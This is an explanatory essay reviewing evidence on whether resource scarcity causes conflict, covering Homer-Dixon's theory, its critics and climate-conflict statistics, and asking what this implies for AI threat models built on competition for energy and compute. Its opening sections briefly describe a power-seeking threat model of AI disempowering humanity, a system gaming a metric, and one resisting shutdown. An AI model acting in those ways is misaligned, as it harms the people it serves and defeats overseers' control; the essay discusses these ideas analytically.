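# Does resource scarcity cause conflict, and does the evidence support AI threat models built on competition for energy and compute?

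## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Resource scarcity is a shortfall of something usable, such as water, farmland or electricity, relative to the demand from people or systems. Many people believe that scarcity makes human groups fight. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon reported in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994) that shortages of land, water and forests were already contributing to violence in many parts of the developing world, and he expected much more of it. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that climate change is "already leading to many local conflicts over dwindling resources" (quoted in Ide 2020, *Quantitative Climate-Conflict Research*).

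A newer claim is that very powerful AI systems would clash with people because both would need the same energy, matter and computing hardware. Like the claim about human conflict, it involves two parties and a finite stock, where what one takes the other goes without. Nobody has ever observed a war between humans and AI, but the long record of human wars and the similarity between the claims can make the AI claim seem like one more case of a known pattern. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) comes close to treating it that way. Assuming that AI agents are driven to survive, it describes humans and AI as two species competing for finite resources, including computing. However, its language comes from evolutionary biology, not from research on war.

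Someone who learns that droughts seldom start wars may draw the opposite conclusion, that the worry about AI is unfounded. Both inferences are incomplete because the AI argument has premises of its own. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), for instance, starts from bargaining theory. In its model, humans affect an AI through the labour and chips they supply and the losses they can inflict, and the AI affects humans through what it produces and consumes. Competition for resources is one of several ways they affect each other.

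### Scarcity

In an imaginary village, farming and herding families share one well. Water can run short because the well silts up, more families arrive, or one clan padlocks the pump. The Wilson Center's *The Essentials of Environment, Population, and Conflict* gives Homer-Dixon's names for these causes: supply-induced, demand-induced and structural scarcity, the last meaning unequal access.

Researchers disagree about whether the definition of scarcity should include unequal access. Schwartz, Deligiannis and Homer-Dixon (2000), in *The Environment and Violent Conflict*, argue that it should, because people experience a shortage through what they can get, and the total supply tells us little about that. They were answering the peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch, who had complained that the broad definition causes confusion. Both have a point. A herder locked out of a full well is still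 short of water. But if researchers count being locked out as scarcity, a finding that scarcity came before violence may be a finding about injustice, and digging a second well might not help.

Economists also distinguish between absolute and relative scarcity. Daoud (2019), in *Robbins versus Malthus' view of scarcity*, associates absolute scarcity with Thomas Malthus, who feared that population would outgrow food, and relative scarcity with Lionel Robbins, who defined economics as the study of how people divide limited means among competing uses. The village faces absolute scarcity if the well yields less than its people need to live, however they share it. It faces relative scarcity if everyone can drink but watering more cattle means irrigating fewer beans. Relative scarcity exists almost everywhere, so its presence cannot explain why some places have wars and others do not. The same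 limit applies to explaining conflict by a scarcity of computer chips, since almost any AI developer would like more of them.

Resource abundance is a local concentration of something valuable, such as an oil field. It can coexist with scarcity, because oil may be plentiful in one province but scarce worldwide. *The Many Faces of Environmental Security* (Selby, Daoust and colleagues, 2024) notes that early research on the environment and conflict focused mainly on depletion and degradation, and that critics have since insisted on studying abundance too.

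### Armed conflict

Armed conflict is organised violence between groups or states that causes deaths. The most widely used counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, which defines it more narrowly as fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side, that kills at least 25 people in battle in a calendar year. UCDP calls a conflict a war if it reaches 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Interstate conflicts are between governments, while intrastate conflicts are between a government and an organised opponent inside the country. Most people call the larger intrastate conflicts civil wars.

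Communal violence has no government on either side. The *UCDP Non-state Conflict Codebook* (Pettersson, 2025) describes the groups as sharing an ethnic, clan, religious, national or tribal identity. They have no permanent fighting organisation but sometimes organise along those lines to fight. The threshold is again 25 deaths a year. UCDP counts the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised group separately, as one-sided violence.

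Uppsala University's *UCDP* recorded 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. Of these, 13 were wars and eight were between states, up from two in 2023, so the old claim that interstate war has become rare needs some qualification. Types of conflict also differ greatly in scale. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 per cent of the world's battle deaths that year, while fighting between non-state groups, including drug cartels, killed around 14,500 people.

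A study can find only the conflicts that meet its dataset's threshold for deaths. A fight at the well that killed six people would not appear in these data. A rebellion by two separate groups would also be missing if each group's clashes with the government killed 20, because UCDP applies the threshold to each pair of opponents. According to the research website Our World in Data, some other projects count only conflicts with at least 500 or 1,000 deaths, while others include confrontations between states in which nobody died. Small clashes in remote places also tend to go unreported in the news, which researchers use to build their datasets. Ide notes that standard datasets miss up to 99 per cent of conflict events in some drought-prone regions of East Africa. If shortage mostly leads to small fights, a study of wars may correctly find no link between shortage and war but miss the violence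 that shortage causes.

### The AI terms

Compute is the chips, and the time on them, needed to train and run AI systems. During training, developers adjust a system's internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. Every later use of the system takes additional chip time and electricity.

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers can only train on what they can measure, and a system may end up pursuing the measure instead of the intended goal. For example, a system scored on how many customer complaints it closes might learn to close them without reading them.

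Power-seeking is gaining or keeping money, hardware, influence or other means that serve many different goals. It is separate from misalignment. The complaint-closing system is misaligned but does not seek power. It would be seeking power if it acquired extra servers, or stopped its operators from switching it off, so that it could keep closing complaints.

A threat model describes the specific steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares building one to NASA's planning for failed missions, in which engineers identify failures plausible enough to work on without claiming that any of them will happen. In the power-seeking threat model, highly capable future systems acquire power and then use it to kill or disempower humanity. Bales develops a different model, in which harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and growing inequality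 make one another worse, and assumes that AI agents with insatiable goals never appear. Evidence about competition for resources could therefore refute or support the power-seeking model but have little effect on the one Bales proposes.

### What "drives" can mean

"Scarcity drives conflict" can mean four things. It can mean that scarcity is a sufficient cause, so that fighting always follows it, or a necessary cause, so that fighting never happens without it. More modestly, it can mean that scarcity raises the probability of fighting on average across the places and years studied, or that it does so only under certain conditions, such as where no trusted body settles disputes.

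Suppose the village has kept records for forty years. The well ran low in twenty of them and stayed full in the other twenty. A council of elders shared out the water in half of the low years and half of the full ones, and in the remaining years the council had lapsed. The records show this many years with a deadly fight:

| | Well low | Well full |
|---|---|---|
| Council sitting | 1 year in 10 | 1 year in 10 |
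| No council | 5 years in 10 | 1 year in 10 |

A low well is not sufficient for fighting, since 14 of the 20 low years passed without a death. It is not necessary either, since people died in two years when the well was full, perhaps over stolen cattle. On average, though, fighting was more common when the well was low. People died in 6 of the 20 low years (30 per cent) and 2 of the 20 full years (10 per cent). This average effect comes entirely from the years without a council to share out the water, when the risk was 10 per cent with a full well and 50 per cent with a low one. In years with a council, the risk was 10 per cent whether the well was full or low.

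The same table therefore supports both the villager who says that drought has never forced anyone to fight and the one who says that it triples the risk. The average also depends on the mix of years. A researcher studying a neighbouring village where the council never lapsed would find no effect, and would be wrong to conclude that scarcity is harmless everywhere.

Almost no one in this field argues that scarcity is either sufficient or necessary for conflict. Schwartz and colleagues, among the firmest believers in a link, reject both claims. They instead treat scarcity as what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a bundle of causes that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In one of the village's bad years, the bundle might be a low well, no council and a killing for which nobody had paid compensation. If any one of these were missing,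 that fight would not happen, although a different bundle could start a different fight.

Researchers disagree about how much scarcity affects conflict on average and under what conditions it does. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a review of causal pathways, finds that support for a link between climate and conflict tends to be stronger in recent studies that account for relevant conditions. In one study it describes, climate-related disasters raised the risk of conflict only in places with both low development and ethnic exclusion.

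### How researchers study the question

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that scarcity is sufficient or necessary for conflict. Testing whether scarcity makes conflict more likely requires many cases, and testing under what conditions it does so also requires some idea of which conditions to record.

Case studies supply that idea. A researcher follows one conflict step by step, through interviews, archives and local history, to establish whether and how a shortage led to violence. Schwartz and colleagues compare this with research on smoking, where the correlation with cancer was known for decades before anyone identified the exact biological mechanism, which made the causal link much harder to deny. Case studies cannot show how often scarcity leads to violence. The Toronto team around Homer-Dixon deliberately chose places that had both, which is a reasonable way to look for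 mechanisms but leaves out the places where scarcity ended peacefully. In the village example, this would mean studying the six low years that had a fight and leaving out the other 14.

Statistical studies cover peaceful years too. In Ide's example, researchers record temperature, rainfall and the outbreak of conflict in 54 countries over 30 years, which makes 1,620 "country-years". They then test whether conflict breaks out more often in hot or dry years, holding constant other predictors such as past violence, democracy or economic growth. Many of these studies use climate shocks, meaning departures from a place's usual temperature or rainfall, as a natural experiment. Ide holds that such work can reveal correlations but never prove causes. That seems too severe for weather, because a civil war cannot cause the drought that came before it, which rules out reverse causation as a source of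 error. Ide's other objections are harder to answer. Plausible changes to a statistical model can make a result disappear. Annual rainfall is also a poor measure of hardship, since a drought after the harvest does farmers little harm. And a solid correlation between drought and violence does not show whether hungry people joined rebels for pay or a bankrupt government lost control of the countryside.

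Expert surveys are one way to summarise conflicting evidence. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) reports the judgments of 11 leading researchers who had reached opposing conclusions. Each was interviewed for six to eight hours, and the group then debated for two days. All agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the past century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced ranged from 3 to 20 per cent, but they judged other causes much more influential and had low confidence in the mechanisms. They were asked about climate, which is only one source of scarcity and can affect conflict in ways other than scarcity. The survey is good evidence of what experts believe and how much they disagree. It is weaker evidence about conflict itself, because the experts were judging the same disputed studies,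 many of which they had written, so their agreement counts for less than 11 independent findings would.

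## The theory that environmental scarcity breeds violence, and its critics

Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population would outgrow food, and he counted war among the things that limit population. Scholars still call writers neo-Malthusian when their arguments start from the pressure of population growth on limited resources. Paul and Anne Ehrlich revived the argument in the late 1960s with forecasts of mass famine. The idea that scarcity also threatens security became prominent later. Selby and colleagues trace it to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when liberal and environmentalist researchers in North America and Western Europe began to ask whether the loss of soil, water and forests could lead to large-scale violence.

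Homer-Dixon published his hypotheses in 1991 and his main results in 1994. That year the journalist Robert Kaplan praised his work in an *Atlantic Monthly* article and compared him to George Kennan, who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union. People in the White House read the article, as Dabelko recounts in *The Environmental Factor*. Homer-Dixon's work was more careful than this publicity suggested, and even Gleditsch, a leading critic, found little of Kaplan's sensationalism in it, as he wrote in *Ecoviolence?*.

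### The steps from shortage to violence

Homer-Dixon's theory is about renewable resources, mainly cropland, fresh water, forests and fish, in poor countries where many people live directly off them. He compared such a resource to a pie. Supply-induced scarcity shrinks the pie, demand-induced scarcity cuts it into more slices, and structural scarcity leaves some people with slices too small to live on.

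The Toronto team named two common ways these pressures combine. Resource capture happens when a resource shrinks while demand for it grows, and a powerful group changes the law or uses force to secure what remains, leaving everyone else with even less. Ecological marginalisation happens when unequal access to resources and population growth push poor people onto steep hillsides, desert margins or rainforest. They lack the money and knowledge to farm this land sustainably, so they ruin it and become poorer still.

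Harvests and incomes then fall, and some people move to cities or to land that others regard as theirs. The state has to pay for dams, food subsidies and relief just as its tax revenue drops, so it loses capacity and legitimacy.

Violence is the last step in the theory, and it does not follow automatically. Homer-Dixon accepted that poverty and social conflict are not clearly correlated. In his account, poor people rebel only if they blame someone for their condition, belong to an already organised group, perhaps a religious or ethnic one, and face a state that is too weak to stop them but gives them no peaceful way to complain.

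A society can avoid all this if it has enough of what Homer-Dixon called ingenuity. This includes technical ingenuity, such as a drought-resistant grain, and social ingenuity, such as the research stations, credit and markets that get the grain to farmers. Social ingenuity usually has to come first. Homer-Dixon feared that scarcity would increase the need for ingenuity while reducing the supply, because groups competing for what is left tend to block reform.

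### One case: the Senegal River valley

The Senegal River separates Senegal from Mauritania. In the 1980s most of Mauritania was desert or dry grassland, and erosion and salt had damaged much of Senegal's farmland. Both populations were growing by nearly 3 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about 25 years. The river's floodplain was one of the few places in either country where farming could expand quickly. After a serious drought in the 1970s, the region's governments sought foreign money for two dams, partly to irrigate the floodplain.

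The prospect of irrigation sharply raised the value of riverside land. In the resource capture that followed, Mauritania's elite, mainly white Moors, rewrote the land law so that black Africans lost their rights to farm, herd and fish along the Mauritanian bank. In the spring of 1989 Mauritanians killed Senegalese farmers in the river basin, and ethnic violence broke out in both countries, killing several hundred people. In Senegal, attackers destroyed almost all of the 17,000 shops that Moors owned. Mauritania's government used the crisis to put the new law into effect. It declared that black Mauritanians living by the river were Senegalese, seized their property and expelled about 70,000 of them. Some later raided across the border to recover their cattle, and the two countries came close to war.

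The case includes every step of the model, but the starting point is debatable. The land at the centre of the violence was gaining value because of a development project. Homer-Dixon treats the dams as a response to scarcity, which makes scarcity the first cause. A historian could instead begin with the dams, or with the Moors' long record of racism towards black Mauritanians, which Homer-Dixon also reports.

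### What the 1994 studies found

Homer-Dixon's project tested three hypotheses with two case studies each. One was that states would fight each other over shrinking supplies of renewable resources, in what he called simple-scarcity conflicts. He conceded that he had little evidence for this. In a list of twelve twentieth-century resource conflicts, he found that ten involved oil or minerals and only two were about renewable resources alone: the 1969 Soccer War between El Salvador and Honduras, and the 1972–73 Cod War between Britain and Iceland. The Cod War involved very little violence. He attributed the Soccer War to the migration of poor Salvadoran peasants into Honduras, so it was not a simple contest between governments over land. He suggested that states seldom fight for cropland or forests because these are hard to turn into military power, and because the countries that most need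 them are often too poor to attack anyone.

He found much more support for the hypothesis that scarcity makes people move and that their arrival sets off ethnic conflict. He estimated that migration from Bangladesh, where farmland was very scarce, had added 12 to 17 million people to neighbouring parts of India. In the Indian state of Assam, members of the Lalung tribe accused Bengali migrants of stealing the best land. In 1983 they killed nearly 1,700 Bengalis in five hours in the village of Nellie. Politics also contributed, since the massacre took place during a bitter election and Indian politicians had encouraged the migration to win votes.

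The remaining hypothesis was that scarcity impoverishes people and weakens institutions, leading to insurgency. Homer-Dixon judged the evidence for it partial, because he knew too little about the effect on institutions. His main example was the Philippines, where communist guerrillas found willing recruits among landless labourers who had moved onto steep uplands, cleared the forest and lost the soil. The insurgency weakened after President Ferdinand Marcos fell from power in 1986. Homer-Dixon attributed this mainly to a more legitimate government, since conditions in the countryside had not improved much. This fits his view that scarcity needs other causes to produce violence, but it also counts against treating scarcity as the main problem, because much of the violence ended while the scarcity remained.

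Khagram and Ali (2006) report in *Environment and Security* that the Toronto project eventually covered 16 cases and involved more than 100 researchers. They say a parallel Swiss project, led by Günther Baechler, similarly found that environmental scarcity contributed to violence within countries, or across borders where at least one side was not a state, but seldom to war between states.

### Gleditsch's objections

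The best-known critique, Gleditsch's *Armed Conflict and the Environment* (1998), listed nine faults in the literature and said that many publications had several of them. Four were about clarity. He said researchers did not define environmental conflict, argued about definitions instead of analysing evidence, confused levels of analysis, and failed to separate wars between states from conflicts inside them. The last fault hardly applies to Homer-Dixon, whose main finding was a contrast between the two kinds of conflict. The other five faults were about evidence and were more damaging.

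One criticism was that researchers neglected political and economic causes. Poor and badly governed countries tend to have both degraded land and civil wars. If poverty causes both, the two will occur together even if degraded land never led anyone to fight. Schwartz and colleagues, who replied for the Toronto group, pointed out that their model already included the strength of the state and the opportunities open to rebels. They agreed that democracy deserved more attention, and argued that careful researchers look for rival explanations while studying a case.

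Hauge and Ellingsen (1998) tested the theory more directly in *Beyond Environmental Scarcity*, using statistical controls and data on all countries from 1980 to 1992. Deforestation, land degradation and scarce fresh water raised the risk of armed conflict within countries, especially smaller conflicts, even after controlling for economic development and type of government. However, those economic and political factors predicted conflict better than scarcity did, and Raleigh and Urdal later found the same ranking in local data. So Gleditsch was right about which causes matter more, but they did not fully explain the link between scarcity and conflict. The environmental data were crude, which may have made scarcity look weaker than it was.

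Gleditsch also objected that the Toronto group had picked its cases because violence had occurred in them. Homer-Dixon had already defended this choice in *Strategies for Studying Causation in Complex Ecological Political Systems* (1996). He was asking whether and how scarcity *can* cause conflict, not what causes most conflicts. He argued that when a field is young and researchers don't know which conditions to control for, it is inefficient to spend much time on places where the suspected cause is absent. A case chosen this way can still count against a hypothesis. For example, Homer-Dixon and Valerie Percival's study of Rwanda set out one account of how scarcity had led to the violence there, then argued against it.

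This is a good defence of the case studies, but not of Homer-Dixon's forecast that such conflicts would probably become much more frequent as scarcities worsened. To make that forecast, he needed at least a rough idea of how often scarcity leads to violence, which he could not get from his cases.

Gleditsch also complained that writers were citing future wars as evidence. Schwartz and colleagues answered that their model rested on more than a dozen historical studies, and that Gleditsch had confused them with people predicting water wars in the Middle East. They were right that none of their hypotheses depended on future events, but the prediction of rising violence went further than the history could support.

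Causation may also run the other way, since war destroys farmland and drives people onto fragile land. Schwartz and colleagues said they had not set out to study reverse causation, but that tracing the order of events is a good way to detect it. This works well in the Senegal valley, because the drought came more than a decade before the killings. It is harder in the Philippines, where insurgency and deforestation went on at the same time for decades.

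Finally, Gleditsch thought some models were too large and complex to test. Schwartz and colleagues replied that the complexity is real, and that because the causes interact, it makes no sense to give each one a share of the blame. In the imaginary village, a low well led to more deadly fights only when there was no council, so the increase can't be divided between the well and the missing council. But the villagers can still estimate the effect of a second well. If it kept the water from running low, it would prevent about four deadly fights in every ten dry years without a council, and none in dry years with one. Estimates like these come from comparing years rather than following one conflict.

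### The market optimists

Gleditsch also doubted that scarcity was getting worse. His view was close to that of the economist Julian Simon, who argued from the historical record that human inventiveness prevents any long-run decline in well-being. Writers of this school, whom opponents call cornucopians after the horn of plenty, deny that the supply of resources is fixed. They argue that when water becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives farmers a reason to mend leaking canals, plant crops that need less water or buy grain from somewhere wetter. The higher price also gives inventors a reason to look for substitutes. If this works, the shortage eases before anyone has a reason to fight over it.

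Some optimists go further and argue that scarcity can promote peace. Urdal (2005), in *People vs. Malthus*, contrasts the neo-Malthusian expectation that population pressure leads to small civil wars with the optimists' view that land shortage in crowded countries can stimulate economic development. On that view, the shortage leads people to invent better farming methods, and the resulting growth makes violence less likely.

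Schwartz and colleagues accept that markets often work this way, but they object that Simon relied on two unusually good centuries and on worldwide averages. They note that the number of hungry people had fallen worldwide over the previous twenty years, but not in Latin America, South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Markets may fail, societies may lack skilled people, and powerful groups may obstruct the changes that would help.

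Markets can fail when property rights are unclear or missing, as in the Philippine uplands, where neither peasants nor landlords had secure enough title to make protecting the soil worthwhile. When nobody owns a resource, no rising price signals that it is running out. Adaptation can also come too late, since a new crop variety may take years to develop while a herd can die in one dry season. Simon's argument is therefore strongest for resources that people own and trade over long periods, and weakest for the shared forests, pastures and groundwater that Homer-Dixon concentrated on.

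As Gleditsch points out, Homer-Dixon admitted that nobody could measure ingenuity. A supporter can therefore say that a country that copes with drought had enough of it and that a country that doesn't had too little. Until someone measures it separately from the outcome, his idea of ingenuity can explain any result.

### The political ecologists

Nancy Peluso and Michael Watts think both camps start in the wrong place. As political ecologists, they study how power and economic relations decide who gets to use land, water and forests. They argue that scarcity and abundance both depend on who controls access. Their 2001 book *Violent Environments* severely criticised Homer-Dixon, and the two sides debated it in *Exchange on Violent Environments* (2003). When an elite seizes land, Homer-Dixon studies the resulting scarcity, but Peluso and Watts think the seizure itself needs explaining. They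 argue that his focus on scarcity hides the real source of the conflict and makes it harder to resolve.

Homer-Dixon's own account of the West Bank in the early 1990s supports their argument. Israel's demand for water, including demand from the settlements, exceeded its renewable supply by about 10 per cent. But settlers used about four times as much water per person as Arab residents, whom Israel had not allowed to drill new farm wells since 1967. If everyone had shared the 10 per cent shortfall equally, Arab farmers would have been far better off. *The Evolution of Environment-Conflict Research* (Deligiannis, 2010) reports a related finding by Gleditsch, whose approach was very different. He and his colleague Henrik Urdal reviewed the Toronto cases and found that unequal distribution was the greater problem in many of them.

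Haiti is a harder case for the political ecologists. After independence in 1804 the old plantations gradually gave way to small farms, and Homer-Dixon concluded that unequal landholding was not a main cause of the country's environmental collapse. Each generation divided its land among its children until the plots were too small to support a family, and the poorest cleared hillsides, which then eroded. By the early 1990s less than 2 per cent of Haiti was still forested. Politics still mattered, since Homer-Dixon says a stable government that invested in farming and replanting might have prevented much of the damage. But he attributes the damage to neglect by Haiti's rulers, population growth and thin soil on steep slopes, rather than to a powerful group taking the land.

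Peluso and Watts also accused Homer-Dixon of claiming that scarcity automatically leads to violence. This was unfair, because he had written that scarcity is "never a sole or sufficient cause" of violence, and they left out the word "probably" when they quoted his forecast of more violence. Colin Kahl, who reviewed the book for the Wilson Center, thought Homer-Dixon's real fault was leaving the steps between scarcity and violence too vague. Peluso and Watts were more justified in complaining that he used the word "context" for almost everything political without explaining how it worked. Deligiannis, who had belonged to the Toronto group himself, largely accepted this criticism, but he also warned against the opposite mistake of explaining everything by politics and ignoring the environment.

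Homer-Dixon thought the most important disagreement was over whether nature can be a cause in its own right. He gave three reasons for thinking it can. Shortage can prompt elites to change the rules, as he believed it had in the Senegal valley. Physical facts such as soil depth do not depend on human institutions. And some damage is permanent, so a country that has lost its topsoil stays poorer even under a just government. The first reason will not persuade a political ecologist, who would say that the elite's power explains the seizure and that the drought only provided an opportunity. The other two are hard to deny. Peluso and Watts replied that they had never left nature out and had written about how the physical properties of oil and particular forests affect the conflicts around them.

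### Where the predictions differ

All three camps accept that institutions matter, so a violent conflict in a poor, badly governed and dry country fits all three theories. Their predictions differ only in more specific circumstances.

If the rains fail for several years in a country with a weak state and hostile ethnic groups, while its rulers, land laws and markets stay the same, Homer-Dixon's theory implies that violence becomes more likely. If Peluso and Watts are right, the drought itself should explain little of the violence, which should depend on who controls the wells and pastures. A market optimist would expect trade and new methods to make up for the loss, at least where people can buy and sell freely.

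If a government evicts farmers to make way for a dam or plantation, political ecologists expect violence as readily as in a drought, even when rain is normal and land is plentiful. Such violence would not surprise Homer-Dixon either, but he argues that shortage gives elites a motive for taking land, so evictions should be more common where good land is running out. It would be evidence against his theory if they were equally common where good land was plentiful.

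The optimists predict that crowded farming regions will tend to become richer and more peaceful over several decades, while Homer-Dixon expects many poor countries to become poorer and more violent. The political ecologists would expect fair access to resources to remove most of the reason for fighting, but Homer-Dixon would expect some of the danger to remain wherever soil has been permanently lost.

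Of these tests, drought was the easiest to carry out on a large scale, because rainfall records cover most of the world.

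## What statistics on climate shocks and violence show

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but war also causes poverty, and bad government can cause both, so it is hard to tell how much poverty contributes to war. Climate shocks help researchers avoid this problem because whether a given year is dry or wet is close to random. A researcher can compare violence in Kenya's dry years with violence in its wet years and treat the difference much like the result of an experiment.

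### Rain, income and civil war in Africa

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall to test whether falling incomes lead to civil war. They studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. A civil conflict with at least 25 deaths was under way in 27 per cent of country-years. Africa suited the method because its farmers depended on rain, with irrigation reaching 1 per cent of cropland in the median country.

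The method is called instrumental variables. The researchers first estimated how economic growth changed with rainfall. In a year with 20 per cent more rain than the year before, income per person grew by about one percentage point more. They then checked whether conflict was rarer when the growth predicted by rainfall was higher. War could not have caused this part of growth, so a link would suggest that income affects war. They found that a five-percentage-point drop in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by over 12 percentage points, nearly half of the usual 27 per cent.

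This reasoning holds only if rain affects war solely through income. If heavy rain also turns roads to mud and keeps rebels in camp, researchers using this method will wrongly attribute the resulting peace to a good harvest. Miguel and colleagues tried to rule out such other effects. Rain was also a rather weak predictor of growth. Its F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was about 4.5, and economists generally want at least 10.

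The economist Antonio Ciccone objected, in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), that they had used the change in rainfall from one year to the next rather than the amount. Rain tends to return to normal after an unusual year, so a fall can mean that that year was dry or that the year before was wet. If a region that normally gets 1,000 mm of rain receives 1,300 mm one year and 1,000 mm the next, the 23 per cent drop looks like a drought, but the farmers have had a normal year. When Ciccone used the amount of rain, conflict was not significantly more likely after a dry year. It was more likely two years after a wet one, which is hard to explain by hardship.

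Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that growth still appeared to reduce conflict when they used the amount of rain instead of its change from year to year, although the result now fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also defended their original measure, the change in rain. People often react strongly to losing what they had last year, so a fall from a good year to a normal one could itself cause conflict. In their estimates, more rain in the previous year lowered the risk of conflict, and more rain in the year before that raised it by almost the same amount, as we would expect if the change is what matters. But neither estimate was clearly different from zero, so we can't tell from these data which measure is right.

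Ciccone also extended the data to 2009 and found no robust link between rain and conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied that rain had stopped predicting economic growth in Africa after 1999, so the missing link was not evidence about whether income affects war. That is a fair defence of their theory about income, but it considerably weakens the case that drought remains a cause of conflict. If economies grow less sensitive to rain as they develop, a dry year should become less dangerous, as the market optimists would expect. Miguel and Satyanath suggested, without claiming to know, that growth outside farming and the spread of democracy might explain why rain stopped predicting growth.

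They thought differences between dataset versions mattered more than the choice between changes in rainfall and amounts of rainfall. New releases of the conflict and rainfall datasets had correlations of only about 0.85 and 0.89 with the old ones, so a result could disappear when a researcher used the latest version for the same years. Both sides concluded that the field needed more local data.

### The dispute over heat

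Two of the three researchers had by then joined a study of temperature, *Warming Increases Risk of Civil War in Africa* (Satyanath, Burke and colleagues, 2009), which found that civil war was significantly more likely in warmer years. The study combined this pattern with climate models to project about 54 per cent more armed conflict in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030, or 393,000 additional battle deaths if future wars were as deadly as recent ones.

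Later accounts changed these numbers. Selby and colleagues describe the projection as a 54 per cent rise in battle deaths, and Stanford University's web page for the paper gives roughly 60 per cent and 390,000. In the paper, the 54 per cent is the projected rise in how often countries would be at war. Estimating the number of deaths requires a further assumption about how deadly those wars would be.

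In 2010 Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, published *Climate not to blame for African civil wars*, a reply to an earlier study. *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* (Bollfrass and Shaver, 2015) lists his four main complaints about that study: it left out relevant violence in the Sahel, counted only the deadliest years of war, covered no years after 2002, and relied on a statistical adjustment called country fixed effects.

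A model with fixed effects compares each country only with itself in other years. Buhaug showed that the result weakened without fixed effects. But hot countries are on average poorer and less democratic than cool ones, so a model without fixed effects mixes the effect of a hot year with the effect of being a hot country. In other models Buhaug controlled for income per person, but if heat causes war by ruining harvests, holding income constant hides part of the effect. Burke, Dykema and colleagues (2010) made both arguments on behalf of the 2009 team in *Climate and Civil War*, and they had the better case on these points. When they put Buhaug's preferred climate data into their own model, the estimated effect of a warm year roughly doubled.

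The dispute over which wars to count is harder to settle. In 2009, Burke and colleagues counted each year in which a civil war killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Buhaug preferred to study the outbreak of conflicts that eventually reached 1,000 deaths, and also looked at smaller ones. Burke and colleagues agreed that temperature was less strongly linked to conflicts counted from 25 deaths, but replied that policymakers care most about large wars and that a bad year may bring new recruits to an existing rebellion. They also found that heat predicted the "onset" of large wars, which they defined as the first year in which a conflict passed 1,000 deaths. Some of those conflicts may have begun years earlier, so there is better evidence that heat makes wars bigger than that it starts them.

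Buhaug's strongest point was that Africa had warmed and become more violent together in the 1980s and 1990s, but after 2000 it kept warming while large wars became rarer. Burke and colleagues extended their analysis and found no significant link between climate and conflict for 2003 to 2008. They noted that average income per person had grown six times as fast in those years as in the earlier period and that governments had become more democratic. *Climate robustly linked to African civil war*, a short letter by Burke, Miguel and colleagues (2010), called for research into why the link had weakened. Six years with few large wars are not enough to show that the effect had gone. But the projection for 2030 assumed that African countries would keep responding to heat as they had before 2002, and within a year of publishing it the team had reason to doubt this. They also acknowledged that temperature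 seemed to have little effect on civil wars outside Africa.

The results for rainfall were the hardest to reconcile. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Climate Variability and Civil War*, Buhaug, Hegre and Strand (2010) pointed out that the 2009 paper had found no effect of rainfall, which undermined the 2004 conclusion that low rainfall led to war. Burke and colleagues then found that conflict was more common in wetter years when they included small conflicts as well as large ones, and they cited research on cattle raiding in northern Kenya with similar findings. But Miguel and Satyanath wrote in 2011 that they had not yet seen a local study linking better rain to more conflict.

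### Averages across many studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, so it depends less on the choices made in any one of them. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel have led three meta-analyses of research on climate and conflict. Because a rise of 1°C is ordinary in some places and extreme in others, they measure each shock in standard deviations, which are based on how much conditions usually vary in that place. If temperatures follow a bell curve, about one year in six is at least one standard deviation hotter than average.

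In 2013 Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimated that a shift of one standard deviation towards heat raised conflict between groups by 14 per cent. Their 2015 review of 55 studies put the figure at 11.3 per cent. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) covered 80 studies and again found that extreme climate went with more violence, but with smaller average effects. In *Climate change and conflict*, a column about the new results, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel expect the average change in climate to raise group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8 per cent by 2050. They had earlier projected warming of two to four standard deviations by that date. On that assumption, the new estimate is about 2.5 per cent per standard deviation. That is a large drop from 11.3 per cent, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier one was for temperature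 alone.

These percentages are relative increases. What they mean in practice depends on baseline conflict risk, which is the chance of violence in a place before the shock arrives. In a country with a 4 per cent chance of conflict in an ordinary year, 40 out of every 1,000 such years would see one. The estimates then imply:

| Estimate | Relative increase | New yearly risk | Extra conflicts per 1,000 country-years |
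|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, one standard deviation hotter | 11.3% | 4.45% | 4.5 |
| 2024, one standard deviation of worse climate | about 2.5% | 4.1% | 1 |
| 2024, change expected by 2050 | 4.9–9.8% | 4.2–4.4% | 2–4 |

On the newer estimate, 50 such countries would together have about one additional conflict in twenty years, even if the climate were that much worse in every country every year. No government could detect a change this small from its own country's history. The same relative increase adds more conflict where conflict is already common. With a baseline of 27 per cent, as in Miguel and colleagues' African data, an 11.3 per cent increase adds three percentage points and a 2.5 per cent increase adds 0.7.

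A small change in risk can still do great harm, because civil wars are so destructive. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel note that a typical one shrinks a country's economy by 15 per cent. But both averages are probably less certain than they look. Many of the modern studies in the first meta-analysis covered African countries, and about half were limited to sub-Saharan Africa since 1980. Studies that cover the same wars are not fully independent evidence. The averages also combine local riots with civil wars, so they may not be accurate for either.

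### How specialists judge the evidence

In the expert survey by Mach and colleagues, the best estimates of climate's influence ranged from 3 to 20 per cent of conflict risk. The experts counted climate as an influence if it made a war more likely, longer or deadlier, so these estimates do not mean that climate caused up to a fifth of all civil wars.

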